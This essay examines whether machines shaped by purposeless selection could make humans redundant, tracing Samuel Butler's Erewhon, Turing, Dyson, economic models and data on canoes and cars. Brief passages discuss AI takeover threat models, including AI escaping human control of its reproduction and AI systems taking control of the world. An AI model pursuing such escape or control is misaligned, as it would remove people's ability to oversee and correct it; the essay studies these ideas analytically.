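# Could machines shaped by selection without purpose make human beings redundant?

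## What selection without purpose is and what redundancy would mean

Charles Darwin proposed natural selection in 1859 to explain how living things can look designed although nobody designed them. Four years later the English novelist Samuel Butler applied the idea to machines, and people still argue about the question he raised of whether machines could make human beings redundant without any human or machine intending it.

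Whether selection without purpose could displace people at all is a separate question from whether technological progress tends that way. Someone can accept the possibility and still think that engineers, customers and laws push machines in another direction.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Discussions of selection outside biology usually start from a short list by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, cut Darwin's theory down to three conditions. In slightly simplified form they are:

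1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Differential fitness: some variants survive and reproduce more than others. Fitness here means how well a variant spreads or lasts compared with its rivals in a given environment.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the features that made the difference.

Some dandelions in a lawn grow tall and others stay close to the ground. The mower cuts the tall ones before they set seed and passes over the low ones. If low plants tend to have low offspring, most of the dandelions will be low after enough summers, even though the gardener never wanted low dandelions and would have preferred none.

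Lewontin's 1970 conditions for evolution by natural selection required fitness itself to be heritable. His later versions require only that the trait linked to fitness be heritable, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why that is enough. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many offspring individuals have.

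The list includes neither genes nor life, and Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work just as well as genetic inheritance. His example of selection without life is an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put a single molecule of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions a mutant that was copied faster took over the mixture, although the molecules were not alive and had no goals. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Over an hour, if supplies lasted, that difference would give the mutant about 42,000 times as many descendants. Without the chemical both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was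 present.

A difference in the speed of reproduction can be enough for selection. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two. If one type splits every day and the other every second day, then after ten days one fast ancestor has 1,024 descendants and one slow ancestor has 32, even though every individual has exactly two offspring.

One known gap in the conditions is that a population can meet them and still not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of two types that each do better when rare, so they settle into a stable mixture instead of one replacing the other. For machines, it matters more that the conditions are easy to meet. In Godfrey-Smith's account, variation need not be random and heredity need not be exact copying. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of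 the population. An engineer who makes next year's model by altering this year's satisfies both conditions. But because so many processes meet the conditions, we can predict rather little about what a process will produce from knowing that it meets them.

### Blind, directed and market selection

The outcome of selection depends on who, if anyone, does the choosing. Selection was blind in the case of the dandelions, because nobody chose which plants spread and only survival mattered. When a dog breeder decides which dogs have puppies, selection is directed. Lewontin's conditions hold equally in both cases, so Godfrey-Smith can say that the contrast between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

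Whether selection has a purpose matters a great deal, though, for predicting what the survivors will be like. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine* against Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that selection will favour AI over humans. Blind selection tends to produce selfish traits, in the evolutionary sense of traits that promote their own spread at the expense of others, with no motive implied. But breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing the ones that attacked people or keeping them from breeding. Others bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control and breeds on its own. A domesticated AI in this sense isn't necessarily safe, since a lethal military AI could be fully domesticated.

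Markets fall somewhere in between. Each buyer and investor has an aim, but nobody aims at the combined result of their purchases. In this process, which we can call market selection, products vary, most descend from earlier products, and buyers keep some lines going while others vanish. Firms also copy features from their rivals, which biologists would call horizontal transmission, so a product can inherit features from more than one line.

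Market selection can favour what people want. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where strictly regulated airlines compete on their safety records and flying has become much safer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a less reassuring example, the Ford Pinto. Ford planned to bring the car out within 25 months to meet foreign competition, and its petrol tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. Passengers can compare airlines' crash records, but few buyers of a new car can inspect its petrol tank. Much of the later dispute about AI depends on which kind of selection is shaping it: developers choosing the traits they want, customers and investors choosing what pays, or programs spreading on their own.

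Dogs show that directed selection can produce docile animals, but they are an imperfect guide here because docile machines could still make people redundant. Even a perfectly obedient machine would put a clerk out of work if it did the clerk's job.

### Three senses of "redundant"

People might be redundant in the sense that production does not need them. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models wages in such an economy. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Computers then come to do all the work that growth depends on, which in his view would include energy, logistics and science. People may go on working beside them, or in jobs that growth does not depend on. No worker can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, but that computing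 power has other uses, so wages stay above zero.

Labour's share of total income nevertheless falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and up to 10^54 for all the computers an economy might one day run. At the higher figure, ten billion brains would perform 10^28 operations a second, or one part in 10^26 of that total. He concludes that such technology "does not render labor redundant", meaning that work would still earn a wage. But output would keep growing without human labour, and this report uses "unneeded for production" in that sense.

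A different question is whether the machines could exist without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for this in January 2026. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if the systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human died. They would have to run robots that maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, etch chips and replace whatever wears out. No such population existed when she wrote, but she thought it more likely than not that one would within ten years.

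The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, his debate with Cotra, he puts the chance of AI no longer needing humans within twenty years at under 10%. His median is fifty years, and he allows a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. His reasons are physical. Robots lack good hands, break down and cost a lot to repair, and much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads. Cotra expects the machines' intelligence to be the tighter limit, and that is improving fast. They also differ over how many people a mostly automated machine civilisation would still need. Cotra suggests it might be thousands, while Lee suspects tens of millions, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered across mines and telephone poles all over the world.

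Finally, people might be redundant in the sense that they can no longer keep the resources they live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes one way this could happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. If machine workers multiply while land and energy do not, each extra worker adds less to output, and wages fall. In the past, starvation limited how far wages could fall, because workers died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. That limit disappears if the machines run on less energy than a human body. The essay gives, as a guess, a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. It also stresses that people could still live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

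The three conditions can occur separately. Most pensioners keep their homes even though production does not depend on them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while they still depended on people for physical work. In that case, people would lose control of resources before the machines could do without them.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case for displacement without purpose runs as follows:

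1. Machines vary, and the features of some spread much more than those of others.
2. Which features spread depends on competitive success and not on anyone's aim for the whole.
3. Those who do without people compete better than those who don't.
4. People whom nobody needs lose income, power or resources.
5. Nobody can stop the process.

Step 1 is the easiest to accept because Lewontin's conditions are so minimal. The kind of selection matters at step 2. If step 2 fails because somebody is directing the whole process, people could still become redundant, since whoever directs it may want to replace them. But that redundancy would be planned, and Butler was worried about redundancy that nobody planned.

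Step 3 is a claim about economics. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses to use AI to a clothing maker that sticks to hand looms. Lee would reply that for most tasks a cheap robot with a person beside it beats a robot that does everything, and probably will for a long time. Step 4 depends heavily on who owns what and who can vote. Step 5 is stronger than the argument needs, because a process that people could stop but don't would have the same result.

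Butler's texts contain the earliest form of the argument. Canoes and cars test step 1, and self-copying programs in sealed computer worlds show what steps 1 and 2 produce when selection is blind. The working horse, which the engine replaced, tests steps 3 and 4. AI products in a market and the AI models that companies have released are relevant to steps 2 and 3, while AI that might copy itself is relevant to steps 1, 2 and 5. Firms and governments that could do without people test steps 3 and 4 for human beings, and attempts to hold a technology back test step 5.

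### Losing share and being eliminated

It is tempting to slide from "machines grow faster" to "people disappear". Some arithmetic shows what is missing. When two groups grow at yearly rates g1 and g2, the ratio of their shares changes each year by a constant factor:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + g1) / (1 + g2)

Suppose that firms run by machines produce 1% of an economy's output and grow 5% a year, while firms run by people produce the other 99% and grow 3%. The ratio of machine-run to human-run output then rises by a factor of 1.05/1.03, or about 1.9%, each year. The machine-run firms reach half of all output after about 239 years and 99% after about 478. If they grow 23% a year instead, they need about 26 and 52 years. Any lasting growth advantage would eventually give them nearly all output, but a smaller advantage would take longer.

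Yet the human-run firms grow 3% a year throughout. In the fast case, their output more than quadruples while their share of the economy falls from 99% to 1%. Lewontin makes the same observation about bacteria. Two strains that divide at different rates undergo selection even in a broth with food to spare, where the slower strain's share falls although its numbers keep growing.

Elimination requires a limit that both sides share. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960) explains this with an imaginary bank that pays one of its two depositors 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their joint savings reach two million dollars, the bank seizes half of each man's savings. The seizure favours neither man, but it stops the total from growing past two million, so as the slower depositor's share falls, his savings also fall, eventually to nothing. If the two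 started with equal savings, his share would take about 47,000 years to fall to 1%.

Hardin's general rule is that complete competitors cannot coexist. He admits that nobody can test it in isolation, because whenever two species do coexist, an ecologist can look for some difference in how they live. *Competitive Exclusion* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1980) notes the heated debate the rule has caused. The relevant part is narrower and fairly safe: a slower grower dies out if it depends on the same limited resource as a faster one and nothing protects it. Hardin thought businesspeople understood this well enough to work against it by forming cartels, selling something slightly different, or getting laws passed.

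The same distinction explains why wages hold up in Restrepo's analysis but collapse in Epoch AI's. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, and people lose only their share of the total. Epoch AI's long-run case assumes that no investment can increase the supply of land and energy, and that computers compete with food production for land.

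## Samuel Butler's machines, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a clergyman's son who decided against entering the Church and sailed to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there a year or two later. In December 1862 he published a dialogue about the book in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper; it is reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker explains natural selection using the cats that European settlers had brought. The cats had multiplied by eating the quail. Once the birds ran short, famine would kill the weaker and less cunning cats and leave the rest to breed. He adds that careful culling also improves a flock of sheep. Darwin read the dialogue without knowing who had written it. He sent it to a magazine editor, praising "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory.

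So Butler understood natural selection before he applied it to machines, although he already treated selection by famine and selection by a farmer as much the same. He was not the first to compare machines with species. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce, traces the comparison to a July 1860 review of Darwin by his American friend Asa Gray. Gray pointed out that people keep altering their boats, for example by changing the rig or the rudder. If boats could breed, they would pass these changes on, people would choose the best sort for each use, and the forms in between would die out. Gray wanted to make Darwin's theory easier to grasp, while Butler wanted to know what such a process would mean for people.

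### The letter of 1863

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life, which had followed the animals as the animals had followed the plants. He compares the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time, and is struck by how fast machines had developed compared with animals and plants.

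Butler takes his evidence that machines have ancestors from everyday objects. He says the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Tobacco pipes had a useless little knob under the bowl. On very early pipes the knob was broad and flat, so that the smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it. Butler compares the useless knob to the rudimentary organs that show an animal's descent.

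Butler writes that "subservience to the use of man" has played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. In a footnote about the pipe, he contrasts this quick but error-prone "human selection" with slower, surer natural selection. The letter therefore starts from something close to directed selection, in which people keep the machines that serve them. Butler doesn't explain until 1872 how choosing machines for their usefulness to people could end with machines in charge.

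Butler's forecast is oddly cheerful. He argues that people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will do for machines what intellect did for us, and that we will eventually become the inferior race. We will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to us. Butler thinks we would probably be better off tame than wild. He says we treat our own animals well on the whole, and machines would have good reason to be kind to us because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors.

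Butler gives two answers to the question of how long machines would need us. He writes that the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, because people would like nothing better and machines already help to make machines. He expects machines to treat us kindly because they will need us. That reason would no longer hold if machines could build and repair themselves without us, which is the condition Cotra's test describes.

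As proof that the machines are already winning, Butler points to the growing number of people who spend their lives tending them, "bound down as slaves". This is weak evidence that people will become redundant. If engines need more stokers and mechanics every year, the need for human labour is growing, and people can be servants to the machines without being redundant.

Butler ends by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. He treats the objection that this is impossible as proof that our servitude has begun. That conclusion is hasty, because people might refuse to give up ploughs and ships either because they are trapped or because they value the food and travel these provide, and Butler offers no way to tell which.

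### "The Book of the Machines"

Butler says in the 1901 preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865, as "The Mechanical Creation", and again for the novel, published in 1872. Its narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a country, Erewhon, whose people destroyed their advanced machinery centuries earlier, and he gets into trouble there for carrying a watch. A scholar had persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would supplant them, and three chapters of the novel give extracts from his treatise, "The Book of the Machines".

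The scholar first argues that machines could become conscious, since consciousness arose on an earth that was once a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have been sure that nothing conscious could ever arise there. Machines show little sign of consciousness now, but a mollusc doesn't have much either. He then considers a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots towards the light. If that behaviour involves a little consciousness, the workings of an engine may too. If it involves none, then conscious people have descended from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines might descend from today's engines in the same way.

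This makes conscious machines hard to rule out, but gives no reason to expect them. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on them, because a machine can take over someone's job without being aware of anything, just as the RNA molecules took over Spiegelman's mixture without awareness.

The scholar worries about how fast machines are developing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years. Machines have made their great advances in the last thousand, one twenty-thousandth of that time. He fears what machines may become at this rate, not any machine that already exists.

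The scholar then answers the objection that machines can't breed. A reproductive system, he says, is just a system for reproduction, and nearly all machines are systematically produced by other machines. People have to make them do it, but red clover can't reproduce until a bumblebee has carried its pollen, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same sense.

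A critic might add that machines don't reproduce their own kind, since thimbles don't make thimbles. The scholar answers that most ants and bees don't breed either, but leave reproduction to a few members of the colony. The scholar also argues that a complicated machine is more like "a city or society" than a single animal, because each of its parts has its own specialised makers.

The bee and clover argument is the best in the treatise. Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents, no matter who produces them. The comparison also suggests how selection can have a result that nobody aimed at. Bees visit clover only for nectar, yet flowers that attract more bees leave more seed. Many separate customers can shape a line of machines in the same way, through market selection. However, the comparison fails over control, because bees can't decide together what happens to clover,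 while a factory owner can redesign a machine or stop making it, and a parliament can ban it.

### Why nobody need intend the result

The scholar then takes up an objection implicit in the 1863 letter, that machines must always be our inferiors because they exist only to serve people and go extinct when they stop being useful. He accepts the premise but denies the conclusion. Because machines are useful, he says, people can't safely neglect them. People who use machinery wherever it is profitable do best, while those who keep inferior machines or don't try hard enough to invent new ones fall behind their competitors and may die.

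Animals improve because they struggle with one another. Machines can't struggle, so people do it for them, scrapping bad machines and building better ones to keep up with their rivals. This only requires a mill owner to want to stay ahead of the mill across the river. The scholar accuses the machines of preying on people's "grovelling preference" for material gain over the life of the spirit, but the process works just as well without any preying or plotting by the machines, or any wish among people to be replaced.

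This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two mills each make a profit of £100 a week, and a new engine costs £10 a week to run. If only one mill has the engine, it takes £20 of the other's weekly profit.

| | Rival has no engine | Rival has an engine |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | £100 | £80 |
| Engine | £110 | £90 |

An owner makes £10 more by buying the engine, whatever the rival does. Both therefore buy, and both end up with £90 instead of £100. Neither wanted this outcome, but neither can avoid it by acting alone.

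Butler's scholar never shows that real machinery is like this. A better engine usually makes cloth cheaper as well as taking customers from a rival, so buyers gain and the owners may too. But he does establish that people can choose every machine without choosing where machines are heading.

He expects the change to be too gradual for people to rebel or clash with machines, because they will have got used to each stage before the next one comes. Meanwhile, giving up machines becomes harder. He thinks mankind would be extinct in six weeks if every tool and all knowledge of toolmaking vanished at once. Steam power has also allowed the population to grow, so a country that suddenly gave it up would have more people than it could feed.

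Some Erewhonians were ready to accept life as well-kept animals. They argued that people had nothing to worry about as long as they remained profitable to the machines, a condition that working horses later failed to meet with their human owners. The scholar does not challenge that condition. He says only that the thought of anything superseding his race horrifies him, as would the thought that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler presumably meant this as a joke, since Darwin's readers had just had to accept that their own remote ancestors were not human.

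Because people can't live without any machines, the scholar asks for less than Cellarius did and would destroy only the improvements of the last three hundred years. The Erewhonians wrangle for several years over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used, then settle on 271 years, and civil wars follow.

### Machines as extra limbs

Butler had replied to Cellarius long before this. "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "a drunken piece of night work", appeared in *The Press* on 29 July 1865, after he had gone home to England. In it, Butler says that "a previous correspondent", meaning himself, was wrong to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind. He argues that machines are limbs that people have added to their own bodies.

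In Butler's account, people's ancestors began adding limbs to their bodies when an ape learned to carry a stick. The stick helped it to walk upright, and later served as a weapon and a lever. Bees are highly civilised, but they have poor hands and never thought of adding limbs, so they look the same from century to century. People now change their bodies constantly. Butler counts an umbrella as an organ for keeping off rain, a pocket-book as a store for part of the memory, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. In his view natural selection still operates, but it preserves ploughs and ships as parts of the societies that use them.

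In *Erewhon* a second author makes the same case against the scholar but loses the debate. He calls man a "machinate mammal" and says that a man digging with a spade has simply lengthened his forearm.

If machines are extra limbs, as this reply holds, they can no more replace us than our legs can. The reply has some force, because a machine that nobody wants to use leaves no successors. What spreads is therefore always a combination of person and machine, not a separate race of machines that could defeat people.

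Even if machines are limbs, some people own far more of them than others, as Butler himself saw. In "Lucubratio Ebria" he says that the main varieties of mankind are now the rich and the poor, since a rich man can travel to England when he likes and a poor man can't. He calls the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". A weaver who tends someone else's loom hasn't gained a limb, and is more like part of a limb that the loom's owner has gained. So most people could still lose out to the few who own the machines, and the scholar's argument about competition applies to those few just as before.

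The second Erewhonian author, who regards machines as extra limbs, worries that they may make the strong and the weak so nearly equal that weak bodies no longer die out. The human body may then dwindle into a rudimentary organ, like the knob on the pipe. The limb theory suits a spade, which does nothing when the digger goes home, but the more a machine can do while its owner sleeps, the less it resembles a limb. Butler had already written in 1863 that people were giving machines "self-acting power". Some later writers hope that people and AI will merge, which is a new form of the limb theory.

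### What Butler argues for and what he assumes

Butler does argue, using clocks and pipes as examples, that machines vary and that some kinds spread while others vanish (step 1). His evidence is thin, since he leaves the classifying of machines into species to better-educated people and gives no counts. But neither of his Erewhonian writers disputes the point, and it needs little support.

Butler's 1863 letter lacks step 2, the claim that competitive success, rather than anyone's aim for the whole, decides what spreads. He adds it in *Erewhon*, where each person improves machines to keep up with the others. This is his most original contribution and the version of the argument that later writers about AI have needed most.

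Butler argues that people with good machines beat people with bad ones, but he never argues for step 3, that those who do without people compete better. A mill with new looms can outsell a mill with old ones even if both employ two hundred weavers and neither has replaced anyone with a machine. To get to step 3, Butler would have to show that better machines need fewer people for the same output and eventually need none. His remarks about self-acting power suggest this, but his crowds of enslaved stokers suggest that machines would still need many people.

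As a result, he says little about step 4, that people whom nobody needs lose income, power or resources. The people in his forecast lose control, but they are still needed and keep their work and food. Butler predicts subjection rather than redundancy, and he hints at something worse only in his proviso that people must remain profitable to the machines.

The letter and the novel differ on step 5, the claim that nobody can stop the process. Cellarius suspects that it is already too late, whereas the Erewhonians do stop it, but only through a civil war. They live behind mountains where no rival can reach them, which removes the pressure that made machines irresistible. The novel closes with the narrator seeking investors for a company that would ship Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland. Butler doesn't draw the conclusion himself, but this ending suggests that a country that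 has given up machines is safe only until a country with steamships finds it.

### Did he mean it?

Some reviewers read the chapters on machines as mockery of Darwin. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He wrote that the idea of machines supplanting mankind was an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first worked out "for mere fun". In the novel he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition look plausible. His target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler. According to the editors' note to the letter, the *Analogy* compares God's government as the Bible describes it with the principles visible in nature, as part of an argument that God created both.

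In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, published in July 1872, Butler repeats that he had no wish to laugh at Darwin. He calls the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" but does not name his target. He had already assured Darwin in a letter of 30 May that the new preface would set the record straight about his "having intended no villainy by the machines".

Butler had an obvious motive for soothing Darwin, who had just hosted him, and he had spent nine years, on and off, rewriting a joke. But his later recollections fit the denial fairly well. In 1880 he wrote that he had believed more in the view of machines as limbs, but had given the rival view more room in *Erewhon* because it was more amusing. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that scholars still disagree about whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory.

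Butler's argument could be sound even if he was joking. But his warning about analogy is fair, and it applies to his own best passage, the one about clover. The clover example shows that a thing can reproduce with outside help, but not that machines will resemble living things in other ways, such as competing with their helpers for food or land.

### Butler turns against purposeless selection

Butler's admiration for Darwin's theory didn't last. He later explained that as a young man he had treated "natural selection" and "evolution" as more or less the same thing. In 1877, when he had nearly finished his book *Life and Habit*, a friend lent him a critique of Darwin by the biologist St George Mivart. Butler went back to the *Origin* and decided that the two ideas had to be separated. He still believed that species descend from other species, but he now thought that something had to give the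 variations an aim. He no longer believed that selection could produce species from variations with no definite direction, because one generation's progress might always be undone by the next.

Butler favored older evolutionists such as Lamarck and Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, who held that creatures vary according to their needs. He added that heredity is a kind of memory. In his view, a chick grows feathers the way a pianist plays a familiar piece, through a habit so old that it has become unconscious. Biologists have since sided with Charles Darwin.

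Butler came to this theory through his work on machines. In the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he traces *Life and Habit* back to his second article on machines, which treated them differently from the Cellarius article. After thinking of machines as limbs, he tried thinking of limbs as machines that living things had made for their own convenience without knowing how. This reversed his approach of 1863, when he had used biology to explain toolmaking.

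The older Butler didn't think blind selection could account for a hive of bees, let alone a steam engine, so he is hard to count as a believer in machines that evolve blindly. Yet his change of mind weakens the argument in *Erewhon* less than one might expect. Engineers vary machines on purpose, but Godfrey-Smith's account of selection allows for that. The scholar in *Erewhon* has to claim only that nobody aims at the combined result of all those purposes, and nothing in *Life and Habit* contradicts this.

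### From Marshall to Dyson

In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. He imagined a device of wheels and bands that learned from experience, because a band tightened whenever the two wheels it joined turned together. The device might also make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and those that were best at finding fuel would run the longest. Nobody chooses which of these machines survive, so Marshall was describing the blind selection that is missing from Butler's letter. He thought this selection might help the machines develop sympathy and a moral character. His paper stayed unpublished until 1994.

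George Eliot came closer to the modern fear in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put unskilled workers out of a job first and the cleverest people last, and finally mankind dies out. Butler's forecast had been comfortable because his machines depended on human servants, but Eliot's need none. Hers also lack consciousness, which leaves a planet full of intricate activity that nobody experiences. Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, though *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she knew the science well enough to have reached the idea by herself.

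Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, his mother remembered. His 1950 paper on whether machines can think lists "The Book of the Machines" among its references. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that if thinking machines were possible, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

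Turing borrowed Butler's conclusion without his mechanism. In the lecture, machines take control because they are cleverer than we are, not because mill owners compete. Turing did write about evolution in the 1950 paper, but the selection he had in mind was directed. He proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material and changes in it to mutations, while the experimenter's judgement would take the place of natural selection. He hoped that this would be quicker than evolution because somebody intelligent would be choosing.

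He said in the lecture that intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would probably be mistaken, because trying to understand the machines would keep them busy. Commentators disagree about how much he was joking, as they do about Butler.

The historian of technology George Dyson returned to the idea of unplanned evolution in his 1997 book *Darwin Among the Machines*, which takes its title and outlook from Butler's letter. According to the publisher's description, life is emerging for a second time, through the spontaneous evolution of intelligence in computer networks, and the new creatures will soon be faster, cleverer and longer-lived than we are. Dyson describes human beings, nature and machines as three players in a game. He sides with nature, but writes that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of machines".

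Dyson doesn't regard this as a disaster. In a newspaper column of July 1997, Weber's *Evolutionary Idea*, he treats communicating computers as an alien intelligence that lives on earth and belongs to nature. On this view, people who see computers as a threat to human primacy are missing the point. He also credits Butler with foreseeing the World Wide Web. A review in Times Higher Education, *Perfection in grenade throwing*, links that claim to another letter, signed "Lunaticus", in which Butler looked forward to a "grand annihilation of time and place".

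Dyson is right that nobody designed the whole internet, but a road network also grows without a master plan, and nothing in it evolves. To support Butler's argument, the internet would have to contain things that copy themselves, vary and compete. The review mentions one candidate, Tom Ray's self-reproducing programs. Dyson watched them on tape in 1994 with his five-year-old daughter, who insisted that the creatures on the screen were real after he told her they were imaginary.

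## Canoes and cars: whether manufactured things undergo selection

Butler's evidence that machines have ancestors was a few clocks and a tobacco pipe. Researchers have since collected numerical data on Polynesian canoes and American cars, which we can use to test step 1, that machines vary and some features spread much more than others.

### Polynesian canoes

The French philosopher Alain applied Darwin's ideas to boats in 1908. He wrote that every boat is a copy of another boat. A very badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody ever copies it, and in that sense "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". On this view selection among boats is blind, because builders copy only the boats that return, whatever their theories about hulls.

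A century later, the biologists Rogers and Ehrlich looked for traces of such selection (*Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, 2008). They started from genetics, where proteins that matter a lot to an organism's survival tend to change slowly because selection removes harmful changes to them. Similarly, if bad canoes drowned their crews, the working parts of canoes might change at a different rate from the decorations.

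Polynesia suits such a test because one group of people began to settle it about 2,500 to 3,000 years ago and then spread out into related but fairly isolated societies. Rogers and Ehrlich took their data from *Canoes of Oceania*, a 1930s survey based on explorers' accounts and museum pieces. For ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji, they recorded whether each design trait was present or absent. Removing duplicates left 134 traits. They classed 96 as functional because these might affect whether the crew survived a trip. These include how builders lashed on the outrigger (a float that steadies a narrow hull) or sewed planks together with coconut fibre. They classed the other 38, such as carved figureheads and shell inlay, as symbolic.

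The study measured how far two island groups had diverged by dividing the number of traits that only one of them had by the number that at least one had. If one group has 30 traits and the other 25, with 20 in common, they have 35 traits in total and differ in 15, so the distance is 15/35, or 0.43. Larger distances should mean faster change, since all these societies had common ancestors.

The distances were smaller for functional traits than for symbolic ones. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here because each island group appears in many pairs. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the traits 10,000 times, and got a difference as extreme as the real one only 56 times. They concluded that selection had probably kept the functional traits stable, because people with good canoes caught more fish, settled more islands or survived. They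 cite some models suggesting that around half the people on long voyages may have died.

The difference in rates looks real, but the explanation is less secure. Rogers and Ehrlich would have accepted either a faster or a slower rate as a sign of selection, so their prediction was fairly easy to satisfy. The decorations are also a poor baseline. Rogers and Ehrlich suspect that islanders changed them on purpose to set themselves apart from their neighbours. If so, the working parts would seem to change slowly by comparison even if no canoes had sunk. They also concede that careful builders who kept to trusted designs could have produced the same pattern without any drownings. Shennan (2008), in a commentary published with the study, points out that a practice can spread regardless of its merits because people copy what most others around them do.

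Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, used the same data but merged or dropped many traits for practical reasons, leaving 65. They tested what best predicts whether an island group has a given trait. Statistical models that combined the order of settlement with local conditions, such as whether the islands were atolls or mountains, received 99% of the support. None of the models explained decoration well, but only four of the 65 traits were decorative.

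Oddly, though, a trait was often less likely to appear on new islands if it was present in the region the settlers came from. Hawaii and New Zealand, which were settled last, had only 24 and 23 of the 65 traits. New Zealand's trees were so big that a single trunk made a stable hull, and the Maori eventually gave up outriggers and double hulls. Beheim and Bell add that the list of traits may leave out designs peculiar to these two places. *Inferring population histories using cultural data* (Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich, 2009) found signs of another cause of loss, the founder effect, in which each party of settlers takes along only some of the designs known at home.

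The canoes support step 1 reasonably well. Builders copied designs for many centuries, and functional features lasted better than ornaments. But we can't tell from the data whether the sea or the builders did the selecting, and step 2 depends on which it was.

### American cars

In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied cars and trucks with a method that palaeontologists use on fossils. They used an online catalogue of spare parts to collect 3,575 models made in the United States by 172 manufacturers between 1896 and 2014. They treated a model's first year of production as its birth and its last as its death.

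The method estimates a birth rate, the number of new models per existing model each year, and a death rate, the fraction of existing models that disappear each year. It also estimates when each rate shifted. Both rates fell about fourfold over the period. The birth rate shifted in 1933, during the Great Depression, and again in 1984, when manufacturers were redesigning cars to meet fuel standards. The death rate shifted in 1935 and 1960. Since the 1980s deaths have outnumbered births. At the latest rates, 0.103 births and 0.118 deaths per model per year, about 16 of the 135 models on sale in 2014 would disappear in a year and about 14 new ones would appear.

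Gjesfjeld and colleagues then compared three possible influences on these rates: the price of oil, the yearly change in national income, and competition, which they measured by the number of models on sale. In the version that fitted best, each rate follows the formula

rate in year t = baseline rate × exp(γ × x(t))

where x(t) is the influence in that year and γ is the strength of its effect. Competition won easily. On a logarithmic scale of fit it beat oil prices by about 800 points and national income by about 1,100. In another comparison in the study, a gap of 5.4 points counts as weak support.

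Still, "competition" here means only that the market was crowded. The estimate of γ is negative for births (−2.3), as expected if newcomers struggle to find room. But it is also negative for deaths (−2.1), so established models disappeared less often when there were more models on the market. If crowding mainly weeded out weak models, deaths should have risen. Gjesfjeld and colleagues suggest that a few designs came to dominate after the Second World War. In their account, experimental models were then too expensive compared with established ones, so manufacturers competed on cost and kept their models going for longer. This explanation is plausible, but anything else that rose and fell with the number of models would fit the data equally well.

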